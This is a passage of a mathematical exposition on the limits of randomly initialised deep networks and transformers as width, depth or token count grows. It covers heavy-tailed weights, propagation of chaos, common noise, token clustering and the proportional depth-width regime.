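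Independence between rows gives each neuron its own noise, and independence between layers means that each update uses weights independent of the past. Uncorrelated weights are not enough. Suppose we multiply all the matrices by one random number $R$, where $R^2$ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The entries are still uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance $1/n$. But in a ReLU network with starting variance 1, the limiting variance at the last layer is $e^{R^2/2}$, which is 1.28 for half of the networks and 2.12 for the other half. The neurons are then independent only given $R$. Balasubramanian and Ross (2025), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, point to similar results for networks in which all the outgoing weights of a neuron share a random variance. The limit of such networks can be a mixture of Gaussian processes.

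### Why the weights need not be Gaussian

Lindeberg's replacement argument explains why only the mean and variance of the weights affect the limit. Fix the previous hidden state and write $h=\varphi(Y_{l-1})$. A coordinate of $W_lh$ is a sum $\sum_jW_jh_j$ of independent terms. We replace the weights one at a time by Gaussian variables $g_j$ with the same mean and variance. For a smooth test function $f$ of the sum, we expand $f$ around the sum of the other terms. The zeroth, first and second-order terms have the same expectation before and after the replacement, because they involve only the mean and variance of the weight. Each replacement therefore changes the expectation of $f$ by at most

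$$\frac16\,\sup|f'''|\,\big(\mathbb E|W_j|^3+\mathbb E|g_j|^3\big)\,|h_j|^3 .$$

The third moments are of order $n^{-3/2}$, so $n$ replacements change the expectation by order $n^{-1/2}$. Balasubramanian and Ross prove a bound of the same form for several inputs, using Stein's method instead.

In a residual network, depth also makes the limit less dependent on the weight distribution. The factor $1/\sqrt L$ on each update scales the third-order error per layer by $L^{-3/2}$, so the errors over $L$ layers add up to order $L^{-1/2}$. This holds even at width one. If the weights are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the neuron starts positive, each ReLU layer multiplies its value by $1+1/\sqrt L$ or $1-1/\sqrt L$. The logarithm of this factor has mean close to $-1/(2L)$ and variance close to $1/L$. By the central limit theorem over the layers, the neuron's final value has the same log-normal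 limit as with Gaussian weights.

The conditions on the weights depend on the type of convergence. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, assume bounded weights with mean zero and a fixed variance, which covers the uniform and truncated Gaussian distributions often used in practice. They prove that every such distribution gives the same SDE as depth grows, but give no convergence rate. Koubbi and colleagues allow sub-Gaussian weights, whose tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian, and bound the error for smooth functions of the hidden states. Agazzi and colleagues bound the distance between the paths and assume Gaussian weights, though they remark that other light-tailed weights lead to the same limit. Hayou and Yang also assume Gaussian weights, so that their network is exactly an Euler scheme. With any other distribution, a pathwise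 proof must first construct Brownian motions that stay close to the network's updates.

The input matrix is an exception. The starting value of a neuron is a sum over the $d$ input coordinates, and $d$ does not grow with the width. If the input has a single non-zero coordinate, scaled so that $\|a\|^2=d$, and the input weights are $\pm1/\sqrt d$, every neuron starts at $1$ or $-1$. In the infinite-width ReLU limit, a neuron in the last layer equals this starting value plus an independent Gaussian of variance $e^{1/2}-1\approx0.65$. Its variance is still $e^{1/2}$, but its kurtosis is 2.26 instead of 3, so it is not Gaussian. A plain network loses this effect of the input weights in the next layer, because each layer replaces the hidden state.

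### Heavy-tailed weights

Lindeberg's argument fails if the weights have infinite variance. For a symmetric stable law with index $\nu$, where $0<\nu\le 2$, the sum of $m$ independent copies has the same distribution as $m^{1/\nu}$ times a single copy. The Gaussian law has $\nu=2$, the Cauchy law has $\nu=1$, and all stable laws with $\nu<2$ have infinite variance.

To keep the updates of order 1, we must scale such weights by $n^{-1/\nu}$. Given the previous hidden state, the coordinates of $W_l\varphi(Y_{l-1})$ are then independent and stable with scale

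$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n|\varphi(Y_{l-1}^j)|^\nu\Big)^{1/\nu} .$$

The neurons again interact only through an average, and they become independent if this average converges. *Deep Stable neural networks* (Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti, 2021) proves that plain networks whose weights follow a stable distribution converge to a stable process instead of a Gaussian one.

With Cauchy weights, the activation can no longer grow linearly. The hidden states have Cauchy tails, so the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(Y^j)$ grows like $\log n$. A bounded activation such as tanh avoids this.

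Single weights also matter much more when the weights are heavy-tailed. The largest of 10,000 Gaussian weights with variance 1/10,000 typically has size 0.04. The largest of 10,000 Cauchy weights, each divided by 10,000, typically has size 0.9, which is enough to change a neuron's update noticeably on its own. In a residual network, the natural factor on each update would be $L^{-1/\nu}$, and the limiting path would move by jumps.

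### How constants depend on time and on the inputs

The constant from Gronwall's inequality contains the factor $e^{2\lambda^2T}$, where $T$ is the time horizon. Doubling every update raises $T$ from 1 to 4.

In the linear network, the coupling bound is about 27 times too large at $T=1$, and this factor grows much larger over longer horizons. With $\|a\|^2=d$, the bound on the mean squared gap between a neuron and its copy is $4e^{2T}(e^T-1)/n$, while the actual value for large $n$ is $\big(e^T(T-\tfrac12)+\tfrac12\big)/n$. The table compares the widths needed to keep the typical gap below 10% of the neuron's standard deviation.

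| Horizon $T$ | Width needed according to the bound | Width actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | 70 |
| 2 | 19,000 | 160 |
| 4 | 1,200,000 | 350 |

The actual gap, measured relative to the neuron's size, also grows with $T$, though slowly, so no bound can hold uniformly over all horizons in this example. Proofs of uniform bounds usually need a drift that pulls the particles back, which a random residual network with centred updates doesn't have. *Uniform in Time Propagation of Chaos for Mean Field Particle System* (2024) assumes such a drift at least for particles far apart, and still describes interaction through the noise as the essential difficulty.

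When $k$ inputs are coupled, $k$ affects the gap through the sampling step, which sums the errors of $k^2$ covariances and divides by the smallest eigenvalue $\kappa$. The mean squared gap per input is then of order $k/(\kappa n)$, and $\kappa$ shrinks when some inputs are nearly the same. The exponent does not depend on $k$, because the matrix inequality in the stability step has the constant $\sqrt2$ for every $k$.

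For transformers, Agazzi and colleagues bound the mean squared error by $c_{N,T}\big((\log L)/L+1/M\big)$, where $M$ is the block width and the constant depends on the number of tokens $N$ and the horizon. They explain how to remove the dependence on $N$ for infinitely differentiable activations, but the $1/M$ term then becomes $M^{-1/4}$. At block width 4,096, that term is 0.125 instead of 0.00024. Koubbi and colleagues do not specify $C$ in their factor $Ce^{Ct}$, and Hayou and Yang do not state their constant either. Such theorems establish that a limit exists and how fast the error shrinks, but we cannot use them to guarantee that any particular width is large enough.

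### Laws converge faster than paths

The synchronous coupling leaves a typical gap of order $n^{-1/2}$ between a neuron and its copy. Research on the Gaussian approximation of wide networks compares only the laws, usually for plain networks of fixed depth. *Quantitative Gaussian approximation of randomly initialized deep neural networks* (Basteri and Trevisan, 2022) also obtains a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, in the 2-Wasserstein distance. *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights* (Trevisan, 2023) improves this to $n^{-1}$ if the limiting covariances are non-degenerate. *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro et al., 2023) proves a lower bound showing that no faster rate in $n$ is possible in general.

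The laws are closer because errors in the variance partly cancel. Given the previous layer, a neuron in a plain network is Gaussian with a random variance, which is too high in some networks and too low in others by a relative amount of order $n^{-1/2}$. The law of the neuron averages over all networks, so the first-order errors cancel, leaving an error of the order of their squares, $1/n$.

In the linear residual network we can see this exactly. With $\|a\|^2=d$, any fixed number $k$ of neurons at depth $t$ have the joint law of

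$$R\,e^{t/2}\,(Z_1,\dots,Z_k), \qquad R=\exp\Big(\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt n}-\frac tn\Big),$$

where the $Z_i$ are independent standard Gaussians and $\beta$ is a Brownian motion independent of them. The common factor $R$ differs from 1 by order $n^{-1/2}$. For a single neuron in the last layer, however, the Wasserstein distance to the Gaussian limit is only about $1.24/n$. At width 10,000 this is 0.00012, while the typical gap in the coupling is 0.014. Hayou and Yang's rate of $n^{-1/2}$ is therefore probably not the best possible for the law of a neuron.

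For non-Gaussian weights, the known rates vary widely. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, with explicit constants, for plain networks whose weights have enough finite moments. For several inputs, the theorem needs further conditions on the activation and the limiting covariance, and Celli gives an explicit lower bound on the determinant of that covariance. If depth grows with width, the general theorem covers only about $(\log_2n)^{1/3}$ layers, which is 2.7 at a width of one million, ignoring constants. Balasubramanian and Ross need no condition on the covariance, but their exponent shrinks by a factor of six with each additional hidden layer. With three hidden layers, the rate is close to $n^{-1/216}$, so halving the bound would require a network about $10^{65}$ times as wide.

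Lacker (2021), in *Hierarchies, entropy, and quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field diffusions*, obtains a sharper rate for particles that interact through their drift. Lacker measures the error by the relative entropy $H(P|Q)=\int\log(dP/dQ)\,dP$ between the law $P$ of $k$ particles and the law $Q$ of $k$ independent copies of the limit. Earlier arguments bounded the entropy of all $n$ particles and deduced a bound of order $k/n$ for $k$ of them. Lacker works with the entropy $H_k$ of $k$ particles directly. Their average drift, given their own positions, depends on the conditional law of one further particle, which leads to

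$$\frac{dH_k}{dt}\le \frac{k(k-1)^2}{(n-1)^2}\,C+\gamma k\,(H_{k+1}-H_k) .$$

Applying this inequality repeatedly, with its first term refined, gives $H_k=O((k/n)^2)$. The probabilities of any event under the two laws then differ by at most order $k/n$ instead of $\sqrt{k/n}$. For one particle among 10,000, this means 0.0001 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

Lacker's theorem does not cover the residual network because it excludes interaction through the noise coefficient, and the network's neurons interact only through that coefficient. This exclusion is unavoidable for entire paths. The squared increments of a path, summed over ever finer steps, determine its volatility exactly. The volatility is random at any finite width but is a fixed function of depth in the limit. A neuron's path at finite width therefore almost surely differs in volatility from every path of the limit, so the relative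 entropy between the two laws is infinite at every finite width.

This obstacle does not arise at a single depth. Grass, Guillin and Poquet (2024), in *Sharp propagation of chaos for McKean-Vlasov equation with non constant diffusion coefficient*, prove the rate $(k/n)^2$ for some systems with interacting noise. Their particles move on a torus, and the noise is bounded away from zero and depends only weakly on the empirical measure. Jiang and Mo (2026), in *Quantitative propagation of chaos for particle systems with bounded kernels*, drop the weak-dependence condition but obtain only $k/n$. In both papers, the noise depends on differences between particles, while a neuron's volatility depends on the unbounded values $\varphi(X^j)^2$, so neither result applies to the residual network. *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) extends Lacker's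 method to coefficients that are not averages over pairs of particles, provided the noise is not zero.

The constants are again a problem. Jiang and Mo's bound contains a factor $e^{CMt}$, where $M$ is explicit and $C$ is unspecified. In the simplest case, in one dimension with no drift, a constant noise kernel equal to 1 and a uniform density, particles that start independent stay exactly independent, but $M$ is about 709. Even with $C=1$, the factor at $t=1$ is about $10^{308}$.

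The linear network achieves Lacker's rate at each fixed depth, even though none of these theorems applies to it. The exact joint law above gives a relative entropy of approximately $t^2k(k+2)/n^2$ for $k$ neurons at depth $t$ when $n$ is large.

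## Why does the noise remain when the number of tokens grows?

A transformer holds one vector of $D$ numbers for each token of its input, where $D$ is the embedding dimension. Attention layers and perceptron blocks update these vectors in turn. An attention layer adds to each token a weighted average of all the tokens, multiplied by a value matrix $V$. In softmax attention, the average for token $i$ is

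$$A_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\beta\langle QX^i,\,KX^j\rangle}\,X^j}{\sum_j e^{\beta\langle QX^i,\,KX^j\rangle}},$$

where the query and key matrices $Q$ and $K$ determine which tokens match. The larger the inverse temperature $\beta$, the more the average concentrates on the best match. A perceptron block is a small network with one inner layer, and it acts on each token separately. The models in this section also rescale every token to length 1 after each update, so the tokens move on a sphere.

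With finitely many inputs and a growing embedding dimension $D$, the noise averages out over the neurons. When $D$ is fixed and the number of tokens $N$ grows instead, the tokens are the particles. They all pass through the same random matrices, so a longer text adds particles but no new randomness, and the noise does not average out.

A perceptron block with ReLU activation shows how much noise remains. Let

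$$G(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\,W\varphi\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\,Ux\Big),$$

where $M$ is the block width and the entries of $U$ and $W$ are independent standard Gaussians. For two tokens $x$ and $y$ of length 1, each coordinate of $G(x)$ and $G(y)$ has covariance

$$K(x,y) = \frac{1}{2D}\,f(\langle x,y\rangle),$$

with the same function $f$ as in the covariance equation for ReLU networks. Two orthogonal tokens therefore receive updates with correlation $f(0)=1/\pi\approx0.32$. The mean update of all $N$ tokens has a variance equal to that of a single update times

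$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} f(\langle X^i,X^j\rangle) \;\ge\; f\Big(\Big\|\frac1N\sum_i X^i\Big\|^2\Big) \;\ge\; \frac1\pi ,$$

because $f$ is convex and increasing. At least 32% of the variance remains, however many tokens there are and wherever they lie. If each token had its own weights, only $1/N$ would remain.

### An equation for the distribution of tokens

To see what this does to the empirical measure, take particles on a line that share the Brownian motions $B^1, B^2, \dots$:

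$$dX_t^i = b(X_t^i,\mu_t^N)\,dt + \sum_k \sigma_k(X_t^i)\,dB_t^k .$$

The noise depends on a particle's position, but not on its label. For a smooth function $g$, Itô's lemma gives

$$d\int g\,d\mu_t^N = \int\Big(b\,g' + \tfrac12\sum_k\sigma_k^2\,g''\Big)d\mu_t^N\,dt + \sum_k\Big(\int\sigma_k\,g'\,d\mu_t^N\Big)dB_t^k .$$

Because the particles share the same noise, the coefficient of $dB^k$ in the last term is an average over the particles that need not be small. The limit $\mu_t$ therefore satisfies the same equation, including the noise term. This is a stochastic partial differential equation for the distribution of the particles, written here in terms of test functions. If each particle had a separate Brownian motion, the last term would be an average of $N$ independent noises, with variance of order $1/N$, and would vanish in the limit, leaving a deterministic equation.

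A typical particle in the limit follows

$$dX_t = b(X_t,\mu_t)\,dt+\sum_k\sigma_k(X_t)\,dB_t^k, \qquad \mu_t = \text{Law}(X_t \mid B),$$

where $\mu_t$ is the law of $X_t$ given the common noise. Carmona and Delarue treat such conditional McKean–Vlasov equations at length in their 2018 textbook on mean field games. Once we know $B$, any fixed number of particles are asymptotically independent draws from $\mu_t$, which is the random law of de Finetti's theorem. This is conditional propagation of chaos. In a transformer the remaining randomness comes only from the tokens' starting positions, since the weights and the input together determine everything else.

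Coghi and Flandoli (2014), in *Propagation of chaos for interacting particles subject to environmental noise*, proved a limit of this kind for particles in $\mathbb R^d$. They describe the limiting equation as inviscid, although it contains the second-derivative term that produces spreading in the heat equation. In the simplest example, every particle follows $dX^i=dB$, so the whole distribution shifts by $B_t$ and keeps its shape. The second-derivative term only compensates for the roughness of the noise term. Averaging over $B$ removes the noise term and leaves the heat equation, so only the average of $\mu_t$ over many realisations spreads out.

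In several earlier models of transformers, each token had its own Brownian motion. Fedorov and colleagues object that such noise does not come from the architecture, because a random initialisation draws one set of weights per layer, which all tokens share. Without attention, a single token performs the same Brownian motion on the sphere whether the noise is separate or shared, so the difference appears only when we compare tokens.

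For example, a very large number of tokens spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have a mean of zero. As they pass through ReLU blocks without attention, the overlap (inner product) of a typical pair follows the correlation equation for two inputs and reaches 0.14 at $t=1$. The squared length of the mean equals the average overlap, so the mean then has length about 0.38. Its direction varies randomly from one draw of the weights to the next. With separate noise for each token, the mean would stay at zero.

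Shared noise can also act almost like separate noise for each particle. Coghi and Flandoli consider noise whose covariance is concentrated at short distances, so that particles far apart move almost independently. In the ReLU block, however, the noise remains correlated even between orthogonal tokens.

### Random perceptron blocks

Agazzi and colleagues prove the limit for transformers with both attention and perceptron blocks. They keep $Q$, $K$ and $V$ the same in every layer and draw new perceptron weights for each one. The attention updates therefore add up in a consistent direction and get the factor $T/L$, where $T$ is the time horizon. The block updates have mean zero and get the factor $\sqrt{T/L}$. As depth and block width grow, the tokens approach

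$$dX_t^i = \Big(P_i\,VA_i - \frac{(D-1)\kappa}{2}X_t^i\Big)dt + \sum_k\sigma_k(X_t^i)\,P_i\,dB_t^k ,$$

where $P_i$ projects onto the directions tangent to the sphere at $X_t^i$, and $\kappa=K(x,x)$. The term with $\kappa$ keeps the tokens on the sphere, since random sideways steps would otherwise carry them outwards. Attention has become a deterministic interaction and the blocks have become common noise.

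The functions $\sigma_k$ describe a Gaussian process over the points of the sphere, also called a Gaussian random field. A wide block is close to such a field because, given the inner weights $U$, its outputs are Gaussian, and their covariance is an average over the $M$ inner neurons. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches $K$ as $M$ grows.

The mean squared path error is at most $c_{N,T}\big((\log L)/L+1/M\big)$. The logarithm appears because the limiting path keeps moving between updates while the network's path stays constant, and the largest such movement over $L$ layers is somewhat larger than a typical one. If we compare the two paths only at the layers, the depth term improves to $1/L$.

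The $1/M$ term comes from matching each block to the Gaussian field at the positions of all $N$ tokens, and only this step makes the constant depend on $N$. This step compares square roots of $N\times N$ covariance matrices, which are nearly singular when tokens lie close together. The rate still holds because, in a direction where the limiting covariance is small, every inner neuron contributes little, so the sampling error is small too. For the ReLU block above, this argument bounds the mean squared mismatch in one layer by $(D+2)N/M$ per token, before the factor $T/L$. The output has mean square 1/2, so the bound is informative only for blocks wider than about $2DN$, far wider than any used in practice. The alternative bound for infinitely differentiable activations, of order $M^{-1/4}$, avoids this dependence on $N$ because it matches the block to the field on the whole sphere.

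Wide blocks are probably not needed for the limit in law. The covariance of $G$ is exactly $K$ at every block width, and only the higher moments of $G$ depend on $M$. As depth grows, the central limit theorem over the layers makes the accumulated noise Gaussian even when the blocks are narrow. The $1/M$ term therefore seems to come from matching the paths one layer at a time.

For the limit in the number of tokens, the proof uses the fact that the finite system already solves the stochastic equation, started from an empirical measure. It is enough to compare two solutions with the same noise and different starting distributions. If the tokens start as independent draws from a law $\mu_0$, Gronwall's inequality gives

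$$\mathbb E\sup_{t\le T}\mathcal W_2^2(\mu_t^N,\mu_t)\le c_T\,r_D(N),$$

where $\mathcal W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance based on the average squared gap. The rate $r_D(N)$ is $N^{-2/D}$ in dimensions above 4 and $N^{-1/2}$ in lower ones, with an extra logarithmic factor in dimension 4 itself. The constant $c_T$ grows exponentially with $T^2$ but does not depend on $N$.

In high dimensions this rate is extremely slow. For $D=768$ and a million tokens, $N^{-2/D}$ is still 0.965. A better proof would hardly improve the rate, because a million points cannot come close to filling a 767-dimensional sphere. The average of a single function converges much faster. Without attention, the tokens are exactly independent given the weights, so the average of any function with values between $-1$ and 1 has a mean squared error of at most $1/N$.

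For infinitely differentiable activations, Agazzi and colleagues can add the three errors and let $L$, $M$ and $N$ grow in any order or proportion. For the ReLU, depth and block width can still grow in any order or proportion, but the number of tokens must go to infinity after both.

### Random attention

Noise can also come from the attention layers. Fedorov and colleagues study a transformer without perceptron blocks in which only the value matrices are random. With entries of variance $\sigma^2$ and the factor $1/\sqrt L$, the limit as depth grows is

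$$dX_t^i = -\frac{(D-1)\sigma^2}{2}\,\|A_i\|^2X_t^i\,dt + \sigma P_i\,d\mathbf W_t\,A_i ,$$

with one $D\times D$ matrix of Brownian motions $\mathbf W$ for all tokens. The noises of tokens $i$ and $j$ have covariance $\sigma^2\langle A_i,A_j\rangle$ in each coordinate, before the projection. The tokens thus interact through the noise itself, whereas the noise from a perceptron block depends only on a token's own position.

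In the model of Koubbi and colleagues, all attention weights are random and independent across layers and heads. (A head is one of several attention maps that run side by side in a layer.) Each layer averages the outputs of $H$ heads and multiplies the result by a step size $\eta$. We can split the output of a head into its mean over the weights and a fluctuation of variance at most $\sigma^2$. Over $L$ layers the means add up to order $\eta L$, while the fluctuations add up to a variance of order

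$$L\cdot\eta^2\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{H}.$$

If this variance tends to zero while $\eta L$ stays fixed, the limit is an ODE in which every token follows the mean attention field. A deep network with different random weights in every layer then behaves like one that repeats a single averaged layer. If the variance stays of order one, the limit is an SDE with common noise. With $\eta=1/L$, this requires $\sigma^2/H$ to grow in proportion to $L$. If the weights have mean zero, the mean field is zero, so $\eta L$ need not stay fixed, and $\eta=1/\sqrt L$ gives a noise variance of $\sigma^2/H$. Adding heads therefore reduces the noise, because each head has its own weights, but adding tokens does not.

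Koubbi and colleagues compare expectations of smooth functions of the tokens. Their error bound is $Ce^{C\eta L}\,\eta(\eta L+1)\max(1,\alpha)$, with $\alpha=\eta\sigma^2/H$. The constant $C$ does not depend on $\eta$, $\alpha$ or $L$, but the theorem does not rule out that it depends on the number of tokens $N$. They then let $N$ go to infinity in the SDE and obtain a stochastic Fokker–Planck equation, in which the current token distribution determines both the drift and the noise.

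| Paper | Random weights | Limit in depth | Limit in width | Many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedorov and colleagues | Value matrices | SDE | None | No theorem |
| Agazzi and colleagues | Perceptron blocks | SDE | Block width $M\to\infty$ | Conditional chaos, with a rate |
| Koubbi and colleagues | All attention matrices | ODE or SDE | None in the derivation | Stochastic Fokker–Planck equation |

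Only Agazzi and colleagues include a width limit, and it concerns the inner layer of the block, not the embedding dimension. Koubbi and colleagues let $D$ grow only after they have obtained the SDE, when they study how tokens cluster.

### Do the tokens end up in the same place?

If all tokens become nearly equal, the network loses the distinctions between parts of its input. Attention with fixed weights can cause this on its own. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2025) studies the deterministic case, in which tokens can stay in separate clusters for a long time.

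Common noise can push tokens together even without attention, which is known as synchronisation by noise. Agazzi and colleagues measure it with the energy

$$\mathcal E_\beta(\mu)=\frac12\iint\big(e^\beta-e^{\beta\langle x,y\rangle}\big)\,d\mu(x)\,d\mu(y),$$

which is zero only if all tokens coincide. They prove that

$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal E_\beta(\mu_t)\le e^{(\varepsilon+\lambda')t}\,\mathbb E\,\mathcal E_\beta(\mu_0), \qquad \lambda'<0 .$$

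Here $\lambda'$ is the effect of the noise and $\varepsilon$ bounds the effect of attention. For $Q^\top K=\beta I$ and $V=I$, attention never increases the energy, so $\varepsilon=0$ and the tokens merge at an exponential rate. The theorem also covers attention that weakly repels tokens. The point where the tokens meet remains random and keeps moving over the sphere. Separate noise for each token would have the opposite effect and, without attention, would spread the tokens evenly.

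The theorem requires sufficiently strong noise. For ReLU blocks whose inner and output biases have variances $\sigma_U^2$ and $\sigma_W^2$, the condition is

$$\sigma_U^2+2\sigma_W^2>\frac{2}{D(D-3)}, \qquad D>3.$$

Any realistic bias satisfies this at $D=768$, where the right-hand side is $3.4\times10^{-6}$, but a network without biases never does. Two tokens that start close together still approach each other in that case, without attention, but very slowly. Their distance shrinks at the long-run exponential rate

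$$\frac1{2D}+\frac{(D-1)(\sigma_U^2+2\sigma_W^2)}{4}.$$

Without biases and with $D=768$, this is less than 0.1% per unit of time. If both biases have variance $1/D$, the rate is about 0.75, so the distance roughly halves in each unit of time. The output bias has a strong effect because it adds the same vector to every token.

Agazzi and colleagues illustrate synchronisation by passing 64 tokens in dimension 4 through 2,000 layers, up to time 20, without attention or biases. With ReLU the tokens gather in one cluster, although the energy theorem does not cover these settings. With tanh they gather at two opposite points. A tanh block without biases is odd, meaning that $G(-x)=-G(x)$, so opposite tokens always receive opposite updates. The energy theorem excludes odd blocks for this reason.

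Random value matrices can also produce opposite clusters. For two tokens with $Q^\top K=I$, Fedorov and colleagues prove that the tokens almost surely end up either equal or opposite. They can always become equal. They become opposite with positive probability exactly when

$$D-2<\cosh(2\beta).$$

With identity value matrices instead of random ones, two tokens merge at every $\beta$, except from exceptional starting positions. With random value matrices, the critical $\beta$ is 0.66 in dimension 4, 1.38 in dimension 10 and 3.67 in dimension 768.

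We can derive the condition from the overlap $Z=\langle X^1,X^2\rangle$. Take $\sigma=1$ and drop the normalisation in the attention formula by replacing the denominator with $N=2$, which changes only the speed. If the tokens are nearly opposite, then $h=1+Z$ is small and follows, to leading order,

$$dh = \big(D-2+\cosh(2\beta)\big)h\,dt + 2\sqrt{\cosh(2\beta)}\,h\,dB .$$

This is geometric Brownian motion. The mean of $h$ grows, so on average the tokens move away from opposite positions. Itô's lemma subtracts $2\cosh(2\beta)$ from the growth rate of the mean, so $\log h$ has drift $D-2-\cosh(2\beta)$. When this drift is negative, $h$ can shrink to zero along typical paths even though its mean grows, just as the median falls in a ReLU network of width one.

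As $\beta\to\infty$, each token attends only to itself, and a layer multiplies both tokens by the same random matrix $I+V/\sqrt L$ before normalising them. A long product of such matrices stretches vectors mainly along one line, and the tokens end up at one of its two ends. The overlap now follows

$$dZ=-Z(1-Z^2)\,dt+\sqrt2\,(1-Z^2)\,dB ,$$

and the probability of ending up opposite is the initial angle between the tokens divided by $\pi$, or 1/2 for orthogonal tokens. (The paper's equation for softmax attention lacks the factor $\sqrt2$, but its proof of the phase transition uses the correct ratio of drift to noise.)

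Fedorov and colleagues tested the transition on the discrete network, with 50,000 layers, dimensions 4 to 10 and 40,000 pairs of tokens per setting. Opposite pairs appeared at values of $\beta$ close to those predicted. In simulations with more tokens, opposite clusters also formed and persisted, but their stability has not been proved.

Another result adds noise to a constant attraction by setting the value matrix in layer $l$ to the identity times $1/L+\varepsilon v_l/\sqrt L$, where the $v_l$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. For unnormalised attention, two tokens almost surely merge if $\varepsilon^2<2e^{-\beta}$ and become opposite if $\varepsilon^2>2e^{-\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ the threshold is $\varepsilon\approx0.86$. The noise repels the tokens because their length is normalised. A positive multiple of the identity moves a token towards the other one but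 also lengthens it, so rescaling reduces the movement, while a negative multiple moves it away and shortens it, so rescaling enlarges the movement.

Opposite clusters probably do not survive in a transformer that also has random ReLU blocks. Fedorov and colleagues leave out perceptron blocks because these act on each token separately, but the shared weights still create noise that is common to all tokens. For the ReLU without biases, $f(-1)=0$, so the noises at two opposite points are independent. At $Z=-1$ the block therefore raises the overlap at a rate of $(D-1)/(2D)$, or about 1/2 in high dimensions, and the tokens move away from their opposite positions.

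Koubbi and colleagues find that with fully random Gaussian attention, the speed of clustering depends strongly on $\beta$. When $\beta$ is close to zero, every token receives nearly the same average and therefore nearly the same random push. In high dimensions, the average overlap $u$ then follows the logistic equation $u'=u(1-u)$ if the initial overlaps are positive. If value entries have variance $1/D$ and $\eta=1/\sqrt L$, passing through the whole network corresponds to running this equation for time $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of heads. An initial overlap of 0.1 rises to 0.23 with one head and to 0.11 with eight.

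When $\beta$ is large, different tokens attend to different places. A Gaussian value matrix maps orthogonal vectors to independent ones, so the common noise acts almost like separate noise for each token. For infinitely many tokens, Koubbi and colleagues prove that the overlap of two typical tokens changes only over times of order $D$. In the limit, the overlap follows the equation for $Z$ above, starting from zero, so the two tokens eventually become either equal or opposite, each with probability 1/2. The result requires $\beta$ to be much larger than $D^2$ and assumes that the density of the tokens stays smooth and bounded at all times.

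To test whether random value matrices matter in practice, Fedorov and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. It had 128 attention layers, embedding dimension 96, one head and no perceptron blocks. They initialised the value matrices either as the identity in every layer or with independent standard Gaussian entries, and trained each version five times for 300 epochs. The random version reached higher validation accuracy, but they show this only in a plot and don't give the final values.

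The experiment does not isolate the effect of noise, because the two versions also start with updates of very different sizes. A Gaussian matrix of this size makes a typical vector about $\sqrt{96}\approx10$ times longer, while the identity leaves its length unchanged. Identity updates also point in consistent directions, so with the factor $1/\sqrt{128}$ they add up to an attention time of about 11 instead of 1, which gives the tokens much longer to collapse. Starting every layer from the same random matrix would be a better comparison, since the updates would then have the same typical size in both versions.

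## What happens when depth grows in proportion to width?

A plain network does not scale down its layers by a factor of $1/\sqrt L$ as the number of layers $L$ grows. If depth grows in proportion to width, the average in each layer still obeys the law of large numbers, but the combined error across all layers no longer vanishes. Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica first analysed this proportional limit in 2019.

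### How small errors multiply

Take a linear network first, $Y_l = W_lY_{l-1}$, with weights of variance $1/n$. Given $Y_{l-1}$, the coordinates of $Y_l$ are independent Gaussians with variance $q_{l-1}=\|Y_{l-1}\|^2/n$, so

$$q_l = q_{l-1}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^2$$

with fresh standard Gaussians $g_i$. The average has mean 1 and variance $2/n$, and it is independent of all earlier layers. Mean squares of independent factors multiply, so for a fixed $q_0$

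$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q_L)}{(\mathbb E\,q_L)^2} = \Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^L-1 .$$

With 500 layers, this is about 0.1 at width 10,000 and 6.4 at width 500.

The plain ReLU network is $Y_l=\sqrt2\,W_l\varphi(Y_{l-1})$, where the $\sqrt2$ compensates for the ReLU halving the mean square. Given the previous layer, the neurons in layer $l$ have variance $q_l=2\|\varphi(Y_{l-1})\|^2/n$, and each layer multiplies this variance by an average of terms $2\varphi(g_i)^2$. These terms have mean 1 and variance 5, so the 2 in the formula becomes 5. Averaging over only the active half of the neurons doubles the 2 to 4, and the randomness in how many neurons are active adds 1. The relative variance is now 0.28 at width 10,000 and 144 at width 500.

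Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, turn this product into an SDE. They measure time in units of the width, so that layer $l$ corresponds to $\tau=l/n$ and the network ends at $T=L/n$. Each layer multiplies $q$ by $1+\sqrt{5/n}\,\xi$, where $\xi$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the limit is the geometric Brownian motion

$$dq_\tau=\sqrt5\,q_\tau\,dB_\tau .$$

The logarithm of $q_T/q_0$ is Gaussian with mean $-5T/2$ and variance $5T$. When $L=n$, the median of $q_T$ is 8% of $q_0$, although the mean has not changed. If the layers have different widths $n_l$, the sum of $1/n_l$ over the layers replaces $L/n$. One layer of width 10 therefore adds as much variance as 50 layers of width 500.

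Hayou and Yang simulated 10,000 plain ReLU networks of each of the two sizes above. The formula predicts that a neuron in the last layer has kurtosis $3(1+5/n)^L$, which is 3.9 at width 10,000 and 434 at width 500. Its cumulative distribution differs from that of a Gaussian with the same variance by up to about 0.02 at width 10,000 and 0.2 at width 500. This fits their histograms, in which only the narrower network had clearly heavy tails. Even at width 10,000 the distribution is not quite Gaussian, and a test with 10,000 draws can just about detect the difference.

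In the proportional limit, the neurons of the last layer have the joint law of $\sqrt{q_T}\,Z_1,\sqrt{q_T}\,Z_2,\dots$, where the $Z_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. Their squares keep a positive correlation,

$$\frac{e^{5T}-1}{3e^{5T}-1},$$

which is 0.10 for $T=0.05$ and 0.33 for $T=1$. Chaos therefore fails, and only the conditional version holds: the neurons are independent once $q_T$ is known. With many tokens, the common noise came from weights that all tokens share. Here each neuron has its own weights, and the common randomness is the accumulated sampling error of the layers, which every neuron in the next layer inherits.

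### An SDE for the covariance

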